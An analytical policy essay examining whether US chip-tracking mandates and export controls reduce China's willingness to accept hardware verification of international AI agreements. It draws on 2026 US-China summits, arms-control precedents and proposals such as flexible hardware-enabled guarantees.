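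Beijing agreed to an AI incident channel within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh among the results of Xi's state visit to Washington. The same item establishes a regular AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost identical wording but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. An incident channel depends on each government volunteering information about its own problems, and neither text provides for checking those reports. The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts saw some value in the new working groups.

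By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the new dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet behind Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and accounts of what they agreed about AI differ:

- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes this at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering major operations only.
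- The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.
- The presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is a much weaker source, and the phrase is also missing from the Chinese account.

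A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be very hard to verify with hardware. A chip might be able to prove which program it had run, but not whether an officer had seriously considered the result before ordering an attack. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Udinmwen (2026) published *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the latest pledge would work.

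None of the publicly announced agreements of 2026 limits what either country may train or how many chips it may use, so Beijing has not had to decide publicly whether it would accept hardware verification. Washington hasn't pressed it to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

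### Chinese scientists and scholars

Chinese researchers have gone much further than their government. In September 2024, senior scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for research on methods that would let states check safety claims made by AI developers, and possibly by other states. They suggested that these methods might eventually include independent audits, software records and security features on AI chips. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

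The Venice statement is the clearest sign that hardware verification had some Chinese support before the mandates. It came eight months before the Chip Security Act and treated chip features as something countries could develop and test together. At another meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists called for verifiable international red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. The CAC summoned Nvidia about a week later.

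The summons evidently did not make agreed verification a forbidden topic for Chinese academics, who were still publishing on it in November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from past cooperation to examine how far the two countries could cooperate on verifying AI commitments. Its 12 authors include the Chinese international-relations scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. It argues that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping shared safety commitments, and so widen the range of risks on which they could work together.

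But these scientists and scholars do not speak for the government. People who join international dialogues on AI safety are more likely than most officials to favour cooperation, and the Safe AI Forum, which published the 2026 paper, also supports the dialogues, so the paper and the dialogues are not independent samples of Chinese opinion. Officials probably tolerate the work, since prominent academics in China would take a considerable risk by publicly defying them. Tolerating it is a much smaller step than letting foreigners examine a training run. A scientist who endorses "security features on chips" in general might well reject a feature that Nvidia had designed and the US government could use.

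### The test ban and other arms control

The negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, from 1994 to 1996, show how China bargained when other countries wanted verification. The treaty's two main ways of detecting a secret nuclear test are an international sensor network, which monitors for explosions and airborne radioactive material, and inspections of suspicious sites. China accepted sensors on its territory and even wanted the network to include satellites, but it resisted giving individual countries too much power to start an inspection.

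One dispute was over whether countries could request an inspection using information from their own satellites and other national systems. The United States wanted to allow this. Chinese negotiators objected that it favoured the countries with the best technology and could legitimise spying. The treaty allowed such evidence despite China's objection, but only if countries obtained it consistently with international law, including respect for sovereignty, which gave China some protection against the use of espionage.

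The other dispute was about who could authorise an inspection. Washington wanted inspections to be easy to start, while Beijing wanted the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to approve each one by a large majority. The final text requires 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. This is a real but fairly modest safeguard for a country that fears an unjustified inspection, because it needs 22 members to vote no or abstain, instead of the 26 it would need under a simple majority rule.

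A US-mandated location check on exported chips resembles the national systems that China distrusted, while a mutually agreed check could resemble the sensor network, whose data all members can see. In the test ban talks, China objected to American surveillance methods but still signed a treaty with intrusive verification.

The comparison has limits, though. China finished its own series of nuclear tests in July 1996, two months before signing, so it had already got much of what it wanted from testing. A country behind in AI would be accepting a cap much earlier in its development. A seismic station also reveals little about a country's industry, whereas checking a training run could expose valuable commercial or military work.

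China was slow to follow through on the test ban. According to the State Council Information Office's own summary, the test ban organisation has certified five Chinese radionuclide and seismic stations since December 2016, two decades after China signed. It did not certify a station in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound until August 2025. The treaty is still not in force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so no member can demand an inspection. The white paper's mention of Chinese participation in "on-site inspections" must therefore refer to exercises and similar preparations. If an AI treaty required new monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres, China's signature would not guarantee that the equipment would soon be working.

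China's record on chemical weapons is better evidence that it will accept inspections once a treaty is in force. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member according to the white paper. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. Of the total, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, where companies have trade secrets to protect, as they do in data centres. The inspectors work for an international organisation, and all members accept the same basic obligations. China also wants that organisation to do more to verify Japan's destruction of the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War, so Beijing evidently sees benefits in inspections as well as drawbacks.

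A chemical inspector can often look for particular substances without learning how a factory makes its products, but it is harder to inspect a training run without learning how the model is made. Chemical inspections show that China can tolerate foreigners at sensitive commercial sites, but not whether it would accept a device that continuously examined the work there.

China has been much more secretive about its nuclear arsenal. In the white paper, the government argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". In other words, it would rather promise not to use nuclear weapons first than let others count its warheads. It also wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts before others join the negotiations. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms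 Control*, thought the white paper might disappoint readers hoping for more detail about the arsenal.

If Chinese leaders saw AI chips as they see nuclear warheads, they might refuse to declare how many they have and insist that the United States, which has far more computing power, accept limits first. If they saw data centres more as they see chemical plants, they might be more willing to accept inspections under a multilateral treaty. The white paper supports a "universally inclusive" framework for military AI and criticises some countries for restricting technology in the name of nonproliferation. Beijing would probably object to any scheme that applied only to China or that Washington could use to enforce export controls.

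### Before and after the summons

The CAC's summons of 31 July 2025 is the most useful dividing line between earlier and later Chinese statements. The US tracking proposals came slightly before it, so Beijing could already have known about them at the time of any statements from May to July 2025.

| | Before 31 July 2025 | After 31 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government texts on AI | The Action Plan contains no provision for verification | The arms control white paper supports verification in other fields but not for AI; the Chinese summaries of the September and November 2026 meetings do not mention it |
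| Talks with the United States | One round in Geneva; agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | A regular dialogue and an incident channel; according to Bessent, a pledge on military AI |
| Chinese scientists and scholars | Signatories in Venice support research on verification, including chip features | Chinese co-authors of Shih and colleagues explore verification with the United States |
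| Inspections in other fields | China receives 701 chemical weapons inspections by the end of 2024 | The government reaffirms its support for several verified treaties |

China's public position on verification by agreement did not visibly harden. China talked to Washington more often, its scholars kept writing about verification, and it continued to support inspections for other technologies. These texts contain no offer from Beijing to commit to hardware verification, so they don't show that it had been prepared to make such a commitment or that the tracking proposals have already prevented one.

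They also contain no refusal, and they leave out several of the points that matter most. The government does not say whether, or on what conditions, it would declare its AI chips, admit foreign inspectors to data centres, let a jointly designed device examine training runs, or require Huawei to build a verification feature into its chips. Because officials had published nothing on these points, they could have become much more hostile to such ideas in private after July 2025 without any change in their public statements.

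## Whether distrust of US tracking carries over to agreed checks

Chinese officials have not said how they would view a chip-monitoring system that both countries had negotiated. Distrust of the United States alone would not rule one out, since governments want verification mainly because they distrust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training, and it makes verification a key part of the plan because of that distrust. Distrust of the checking method itself would be a bigger obstacle. The proposed coalition would rely partly on tracking AI chips, so a Chinese official who already saw chip tracking as a tool the United States uses against China might reject the treaty version too.

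### Who makes the claim

No one appears to have published the full claim, at least in English, but several writers have made parts of it. Transformer reports that the tracking bill "appears to have fueled concerns from Chinese authorities", then turns to Nvidia's market share. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the bill's measures will "preserve global trust" in American technology. The state-run channel CGTN (2025) warned that "If every advanced chip carries embedded tracking, we risk eroding trust". All three are mainly about confidence in American products. A customer who loses confidence in Nvidia can buy from Huawei, but a government negotiating a treaty can ask to inspect the design, demand the same access in return, or insist on different hardware.

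Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse come closer to the treaty question. In June 2025 they listed the Chip Security Act among existing proposals for hardware mechanisms and named "the possibility of unilateral control" as a danger for any such system meant to support an international agreement. They did not say that the Act had made this danger worse.

The claim is therefore mostly implied, and nobody has had to explain how an export-enforcement measure would undermine a treaty. It could do so in at least three ways. The mandate might convince Chinese officials that American proposals are insincere. Officials who have called on-chip features backdoors might be hurt politically if they accepted them. Or the people and companies needed to build a joint system might come to look like tools of US enforcement.

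### What a mandate suggests about American motives

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 70% chance that American proposals for verifying an AI agreement are mainly a pretext for monitoring and limiting China's computing power. Congress then passes a chip tracking mandate. The official thinks a mandate was 90% likely if the proposals are a pretext and 60% likely if they are sincere, because smuggling gives Washington a reason to track chips either way. These numbers are illustrative.

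Bayes' rule shows how far the official's belief should move. The chance that the proposals are a pretext and a mandate follows is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance that they are sincere and a mandate follows is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Once the mandate has passed, the chance of a pretext is

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) ≈ 0.78.

So the official's belief in bad faith rises from 70% to about 78%. If the official had thought a mandate 60% likely under either good or bad faith, the belief would have stayed at 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70. A mandate damages trust only to the extent that it is more likely under bad faith than under good faith. Large-scale smuggling brings those two likelihoods closer together.

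An increase of eight points may understate the damage, though. The claim compares a world with a mandate to a world without one, and American restraint would have given the official some reason to be less suspicious.

| Chance of a mandate if the proposals are a pretext / sincere | Belief in a pretext after a mandate | Belief in a pretext if there is no mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 78% | 37% |
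| 45% / 30% | 78% | 65% |
| 60% / 60% | 70% | 70% |

In the top row, the official expects a mandate, so its absence would be surprising and cut the suspicion by almost half, to 37%. Most of the mandate's harm would then come from losing the chance to reassure Beijing. But 37% is probably too optimistic. American chip companies lobby against tracking, so if Congress did nothing, an official could easily credit the companies rather than Washington's good intentions. The middle row allows for this by halving both chances of a mandate. A mandate still raises the suspicion to 78%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 65%.

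#### How much the export controls had already done

The official's 70% already reflects earlier events. Suppose the official started at 54% and thought the October 2022 chip controls were twice as likely if Washington's later proposals were a pretext as if they were not. The controls alone would have raised the belief to 70%, an increase of 16 points, before anyone in Congress proposed tracking. The mandate would then add another 8 points.

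Even that may overstate the support for the claim. A government that restricts where chips can go will usually want to know where they went, so an official who has already taken the controls into account will not be very surprised by a mandate to enforce them. The two chances in the example should probably be closer together than 90% and 60%. Export controls may therefore have done most of the harm.

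The bill's original clauses on studying workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips were more revealing than the basic tracking requirement, because catching smugglers doesn't strictly require either. If the official thought those clauses were three times as likely if the bill was a pretext as if it wasn't, the official's belief that it was a pretext would rise from 70% to about 88%. That belief should likewise have fallen somewhat when Congress removed the clauses, but only if Chinese officials noticed and thought the change was sincere.

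Foreign readers may be slow to notice such changes. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a March commentary from Fudan, one of China's leading universities, still described the bill as introduced, which would have required chips to have location checks built in. Eight months earlier, a House draft had offered ways to comply without changing the chip. The commentary warned that if US export rules required such checks, even research institutions in Europe or Asia could come within "the traceable reach of the U.S. regulatory system". It presented the checks as one part of a wider system of American licences, inspections and investment demands, and did not call them a backdoor. This suggests that at least some Chinese analysts don't separate tracking from the controls it would enforce.

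American supporters of the bill have also given Chinese officials reasons to doubt their motives and reassurances. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues for the bill partly on the grounds that "China can't compete without our chips." *The Chip Security Act*, the group's page answering critics, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only means that the bill does not require them.

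The US government's secret use of trackers in chip shipments is probably worse evidence of its intent than anything in the bill, because the bill was public. After Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025, *US tracking device claims under lens* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, cited experts who said it undermined trust in American technology. Two days later, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (CGTN, 2025) described the Chip Security Act and said that "such mechanisms" had reportedly already turned up in some US exports. That confused a device hidden in a shipment with a feature of a chip. The hidden trackers would have caused suspicion even without the bill, but CGTN's audience had little reason to distinguish the two after the state broadcaster had conflated them.

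#### Distrust that predates the bill

China had reasons to distrust American hardware long before the 2025 report of hidden trackers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents about the agency's surveillance. They showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's networks, and that it had intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted hidden devices in it before sending it on. A Chinese official who remembered this would have found the 2025 report familiar.

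China reacted to the leaks with restrictions of its own, more than a decade before the Chip Security Act. In May 2014 the government barred Windows 8 from new central government computers and announced security vetting for important technology products. A central government purchasing list had once included dozens of products from the American network company Cisco, but by the end of that year it included none.

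The CAC's 2023 decision against Micron also came two years before the bill. The regulator said that Micron's products had serious security problems but published no technical details, and chip tracking was not part of the dispute. Many observers saw the decision as retaliation because it came seven months after the US chip controls. Whether the motive was fear or retaliation, Beijing was willing to restrict American chips on security grounds before Congress considered a tracking bill.

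Older suspicions extend to technical standards, which matter more for a treaty because the parties would have to agree on some. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), from a series on hardware for verifying AI agreements, mentions speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES was at least partly wrong. Critics most distrusted one part of its design, but around 1990 researchers found that this part protected the cipher against a method of attack that was not publicly known when the standard came out in the 1970s. A suspicion that outsiders can't check may last for many years even when the suspected feature is helpful.

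This history can support either side. If an official already thought it 95% likely that American proposals were a pretext, the mandate in the example would raise that only to about 97%, so it would do little further damage. But the same history makes Chinese fears about tracking easier to believe and may lead officials to dismiss reassurances they might otherwise have accepted.

### The political price of accepting a "backdoor"

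The CAC put location tracking and remote shutdown in the same complaint, and state-linked media then presented several other on-chip features as backdoors. An official who later recommended an agreement that used such features would have to explain why they had become acceptable. Rivals in the bureaucracy could quote the government's earlier statements against that official, and Chinese chip companies that had gained from the warnings would have a reason to support those rivals.

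How much this distrust would hinder an agreement depends on what the agreement requires. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification and four include kill switches. Under the proposals with kill switches, China would have to accept roughly what the CAC had denounced.

The design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), has a similar problem. A secure processor would monitor the information going in and out of an AI chip and block any computation that broke the agreed rules. The chip would also disable itself if it detected tampering. Several authorised parties would have to approve each change to the rules, so Washington could not change them alone. This is an important legal and technical difference, but a Chinese newspaper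 could still accurately report that the device can stop a Chinese computer from working.

Other checks would be easier to defend in public. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspections, which require no new chip feature. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes another option, in which a government would publicly take responsibility for each chip instead of giving its exact location, and inspectors could check the claim at short notice. This would suit chips in military facilities, whose locations a government is unlikely to reveal.

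However, inspectors can also provoke political objections. The Fudan commentary objected to American officials entering foreign data centres to examine servers and read operating logs, which it called a direct challenge to the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. It also criticised a withdrawn US licensing proposal as largely "one-way" transparency. Reciprocal inspections would address the complaint about one-way transparency, but some officials would presumably still object to foreign inspectors entering their country's data centres.

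#### Whether Beijing could change its position

There are signs that Beijing could manage the political difficulty of accepting agreed checks. Chen, who read the CAC's summons of Nvidia as a message to a domestic audience, pointed out that such summonses can end quietly, as one involving Walmart did in 2025. About six months after the Nvidia summons, Beijing approved some purchases of the H200. In mid-August 2025, two weeks after the summons, the CGTN article that warned about eroding trust also said that a rules-based approach "can coexist with prudent export control". CGTN's audience is mainly foreign, so the line doesn't bind anyone in Beijing, but it suggests that state media were not under orders to reject every conceivable check.

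Chinese leaders also have more control than most leaders over how their press would describe a change of position. They could say that China had refused an American backdoor and then forced Washington to accept a fair system with Chinese-designed parts, and the earlier warnings would support that account.

Governments have agreed by treaty to monitoring they had earlier refused from a rival. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage, but in 1992 Russia signed a multilateral treaty based on it. The Soviet Union also resisted intrusive inspections for decades before signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty let American inspectors monitor the missiles leaving a Soviet factory, and Soviet inspectors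 do the same at an American plant.

China made a similar change with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It denounced the treaty as discriminatory for many years, then joined in 1992. But it joined as one of five recognised nuclear powers, so the treaty's unequal terms favoured it.

These cases show that public hostility doesn't have to be permanent, but the change was slow, taking 37 years for aerial photography and 24 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union changed its position on inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and Russia signed the aerial treaty only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. If leaders wanted an AI agreement within a few years, even a five-year delay could prevent it.

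### Researchers and companies with two roles

Few people know how to design verification for AI chips, and several of them have worked on both export enforcement and international agreements. Onni Aarne is the clearest example. Aarne co-wrote a report from a Washington think tank, CNAS (2024), that proposed "operating licenses", which a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically to keep a chip working. The report said the licenses would be useful against owners who had acquired chips in violation of export controls. It appears to be the report that the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian attacked in August 2025. Aarne also co-wrote IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which offered location checks as an aid to export enforcement a year before the Chip Security Act. In 2025 Aarne co-wrote two major works on verifying international agreements, *Verification for International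 AI Governance* and the flexHEG report with James Petrie.

Others have similarly mixed records:

- Petrie told Transformer, for an article about the Chip Security Act, that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking.
- Avellar and Erich Grunewald call export controls "indispensable" for shaping frontier AI in the same paper that recommends their methods for monitoring future agreements.
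- Janet Egan of CNAS is a co-author of *Verification for International AI Governance*. The Fudan commentary cites Egan as a critic of American chip sales to China.

Some researchers who have proposed ways to verify AI agreements have also proposed ways to enforce American chip controls. There is nothing sinister in this, since the engineering is similar, the field is small, and the US government has been more interested in smuggling than in treaties. But a Chinese security official who checked who wrote a verification proposal would quickly find the overlap, and might reasonably wonder whether they had designed the system with both uses in mind.

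Nvidia has the same problem on a larger scale, now that it plans to make foreign cloud companies use its monitoring tool. A joint system would probably need Nvidia's cooperation, because only Nvidia can change much of the private low-level software on its chips. If Beijing sees Nvidia as part of US enforcement, that cooperation might make it trust the system less.

There is little evidence so far that Chinese participants have refused to work with anyone because they distrust US tracking. Chinese scholars have kept working with foreign colleagues on verification, though they may be less suspicious than the security agencies that would have to approve a real device.

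#### Other sponsors and shared designs

Sponsors outside the US government could make hardware verification easier for China to accept. A British government agency, ARIA, commissioned the flexHEG series, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. Beijing would probably be more comfortable with a UN project than with one funded by the US Commerce Department. But UN sponsorship would not change what the hardware could do, and the brief also discusses using hardware to "monitor, regulate, and control" AI development.

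A better answer may be to make the designers' motives matter less. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to do this:

1. **Review an existing design.** International experts would examine it and ask its designers to justify each choice. This is the quickest option, but commercial security hardware may be too weak for a treaty, and experts could miss a subtle flaw.
2. **Design something new together.** Each country's engineers would see every decision as it was made, which would make a backdoor harder to slip in.
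3. **Use overlapping parts from rival countries.** Data would pass through two security processors, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

The third option deals well with secret spying, but it brings back China's fear of remote shutdown. If a mismatch locks the device, whoever controls one processor may be able to lock it deliberately by producing a wrong answer. Negotiators could have a mismatch trigger an inspection instead, but a suspicious computation would then continue for longer.

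Both sides would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in every 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one, but with 100 devices the chance would be only about 10%. Testing at this rate might deter large-scale cheating on training limits, which would take many chips. It would do little to prevent the theft of a powerful model, which might take only one compromised device. Other safeguards, such as cameras and staff from each side in the factory, would have to cover that risk.

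The most advanced chips are the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that no known method can image all the layers of such a chip without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could take apart dozens of clean chips and still not know whether the next one was clean. The report says the political prospects are better for verification devices outside the AI chip, which manufacturers could build with older, simpler technology that both sides can examine. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes neutral authorities that would check production for rival countries, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips.

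These ideas would help with distrust of Washington, whatever its cause. They also mean that a well-designed agreement might not use Nvidia's features, so a tracking mandate that made China distrust those features need not ruin a later agreement. The damage would be greater if negotiators were in a hurry and had to rely on features already on the chips.

### Separating tracking from export controls

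An experiment with Chinese policy experts could give the clearest answer. Researchers would describe the same reciprocal verification system, with equal access for both countries, to three randomly assigned groups and ask whether China should accept it. The first group would read only the description, the second would first read a reminder of US chip controls, and the third would first read about both the controls and the tracking mandate. A difference in acceptance between the first two groups would be an effect of the export controls, and lower acceptance in the third group than in the second would be an effect of the tracking mandate. Experts' views may differ from ministers' views. Some experts might also give the answer they thought was safe, but that problem would affect all three groups.

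Real negotiations would provide rougher evidence. If Chinese negotiators asked Washington to repeal the mandate or drop location checks, but accepted other checks that revealed just as much, tracking would probably be the cause of their distrust. If they asked for more chips, or rejected every American proposal whatever method it used, the broader controls would be a better explanation.

In early 2026, US export controls loosened while chip tracking advanced, which partly separated the effects of the two. In January Washington eased its policy on H200 sales, and in March a House committee unanimously approved the tracking bill. China's public position on verification did not visibly harden afterwards, but Beijing had said so little on the subject that this is only weak evidence against a large effect from tracking. As for the looser controls, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and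 Tran, 2026) found no sign in February that access to the H200 had altered China's push for domestic chips.

The defence bill now before Congress is due to include both the Chip Security Act and a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, so an angry Chinese response this month could be about either. China's behaviour at two later dates may make the causes easier to separate. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the timetable in the June draft, the Commerce Department will have to propose its tracking rule by about September 2027. If Chinese officials pulled back from verification talks then, and chip sales were no more restricted than before, tracking would be the more likely cause. The Blackwell ban could end in mid-2028 while the tracking rule stayed in force. If China then became more open to verification, export controls would look like the bigger obstacle.

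## Whether a tested mechanism must come before a mutual agreement

Even if a tracking mandate made Beijing more suspicious, it could make an agreement more likely by producing a mechanism that both governments later wanted to use. Avellar and Grunewald describe export enforcement as "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that could support later AI agreements, and the same work would help catch smugglers now.

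Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that export enforcement can come before international verification because hardware that enforces one country's export rules "need not be internationally trustworthy". Other countries don't have to rely on its results. But an export enforcement programme can succeed without China's trust, so it gives engineers little practice in designing hardware that China would trust.

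People who make this argument could mean that the United States and China cannot reach an agreement until somebody has proved that an on-chip mechanism works. If that is true, a mandate might be worth considerable diplomatic damage. They could also mean only that experience with real chips, owners and smugglers would help negotiators. Then the case for a mandate depends on how useful the experience is and whether anyone can get it less provocatively.

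### Whether an on-chip mechanism is necessary

None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared uses on-chip verification alone. The four that include it also include separate monitoring devices and on-site inspectors. The other four have no on-chip verification, but three would control the hardware in other ways, such as kill switches or expiring operating licences.

Inspections could begin much sooner than any new chip feature could be ready. Scher and Thiergart think that teams could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, with inspectors or approved devices continuing to confirm that they stay off. This would be crude and expensive.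 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a price of $30,000 per H100 in a cost estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. At that price, 100,000 idle chips would be $3 billion of unused equipment. The parties could therefore verify an agreement without a tested mechanism, though it might cost more or permit less.

Governments have also improved verification after signing agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, and Avellar and Grunewald partly blame its heavy reliance on routine inspections of particular facilities. The agency learned from running these inspections under a treaty and began to judge each country on a much wider range of information. Similarly, China signed the nuclear test ban treaty two decades before the treaty organisation certified the first Chinese monitoring stations.

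Hidden data centres are a harder problem for inspectors. The amount of computation that a group of chips performs is

computation = peak speed × share of that speed used × time × number of chips.

An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, the most the draft agreement would allow for training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. A data centre with 1,000 could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, so inspectors might not know to visit it.

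A chip designed to refuse forbidden work would refuse it even in a secret building. Baker and colleagues include such "compliance-locked" chips among their options for this reason, though they warn that making them tamper-proof is a major technical challenge. Most chips already in use would lack the feature. It also closely resembles the remote shutdown that the CAC complained about.

The need for a proven on-chip mechanism also depends on how low the training limit is. Two of the other proposals ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s almost ten months, and a site with that many chips is much harder to hide. The mechanism therefore looks like a precondition only for an agreement that sets a low limit but still lets most chips run.

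### What officials would learn from export enforcement

Field experience would almost certainly help. The harder question is how much of it would carry over to a treaty.

The rate of false alarms is probably the most useful thing a large programme could measure. Suppose that 100,000 exported chips are subject to a location check, that smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and that the check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 2% of the others. These figures are invented because there are no good public ones. The check would correctly flag 950 chips and wrongly flag 1,980, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. An export officer can often resolve a false alarm by calling the owner. Between Washington and Beijing, the same alarm could lead to an accusation of cheating, so negotiators would want to know the rate before deciding how the two sides should respond to an alarm.

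Officials would also learn how often chips fail to answer because of broken equipment, how much staff time each case takes, and how often inspectors find damaged seals or swapped labels. They might also learn whether anyone can extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security issue for on-chip location checks, since someone with the key could make a chip appear to be elsewhere.

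Much of this experience need not involve the chip itself. Of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe, only the delay-based check depends on a chip feature. One of the others is a live video tour in which an auditor tells the staff where to walk and what to hold up to the camera, which makes it harder to substitute AI-generated video. The method closest to checking a limit on training uses the formula above to audit how much computation a cloud company supplies to each customer. Its accuracy depends on knowing what share of their peak speed the chips ran at. If the company assumes 40% and the true figure is 50%, the audit misses a fifth of the computation.

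An export programme would not settle whether a mechanism could verify a treaty. In export control, the US government trusts Nvidia and distrusts some of the people who own its chips. American inspectors checking Huawei's chips under a treaty would have to allow for the possibility that the designer, factory, cloud company and user were all working together to deceive them. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out many of the usual ways of securing computers, because those rely on trusting at least one of those parties. A government also has far more resources than a smuggling ring, so it might be able to defeat a mechanism that stops smugglers.

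BIS would not automatically learn how many diverted chips the checks missed. It could estimate this by secretly moving some chips and seeing whether anyone reported them missing. But it would have good reason to hide the results from smugglers, and Chinese experts would then have to take Washington's word that the mechanism worked.

A treaty may also be technically unable to use the best-known export mechanism, the delay-based check. The check needs a network connection, but Baker and colleagues suggest that in many cases a treaty's monitoring devices should have no internet connection, so that they can't easily leak secrets or receive a hostile command. They note that rapid remote challenges may be incompatible with that restriction.

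### Getting the evidence without a mandate

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the technology, then having world-class attackers try to break it, and only then manufacturing it for wide use. An international competition or the intelligence agencies could supply the attackers. If Commerce relied on electronic checks to meet a one-year deadline, they might be widely used before much of that testing was done.

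Some of the work is already happening without a legal requirement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined that used secure chip features to keep AI safety tests confidential. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a much larger effort, a dedicated US verification project that would develop hardware mechanisms and seek international collaboration on standards. The proposal assumes that the US government has taken control of advanced AI development, but a verification project would need funding, not that control.

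Funding is a good argument for relying on export enforcement. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on flexHEG devices, the tamper-resistant processors that would monitor AI chips, and they expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Most of that would have nothing to do with verifying AI chips, but Congress is probably more willing to pay for catching smugglers than for preparing a treaty that nobody is negotiating.

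A joint trial could be fairly cheap. American and Chinese engineers could design monitors together and install them on a few hundred servers in a third country, running work that neither side minded revealing. In some weeks one team would secretly run a forbidden job, and the other team would have to identify those weeks. Both governments would then have the same record of missed violations and false alarms, and would know how the engineers had obtained it.

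The small scale would limit what they learned. If a team caught all 20 violations in a test, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as one in seven. Testing on a few hundred servers would also teach them little about the cost of monitoring a million chips.

| What negotiators would want to know | Export programme | Joint trial |
|---|---|---|
| How often honest owners set off alarms | Good evidence, from many chips | Limited evidence |
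| Cost and equipment failures | Good evidence | Rough estimates |
| What smugglers try | Good evidence about those it catches | Little evidence |
| Whether a government could defeat the check | Little evidence | Good evidence, if skilled attackers take part |
| Whether the check can identify a forbidden training run | Little evidence | Good evidence |
| Whether the check leaks secrets | Little evidence | Some evidence |

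The joint trial would better answer the questions specific to a treaty, and the United States could pursue it without a mandate. But it would need China's consent, which China might refuse. An American research programme could go ahead without China and answer some of the same questions, though Chinese officials would have less reason to believe the results.

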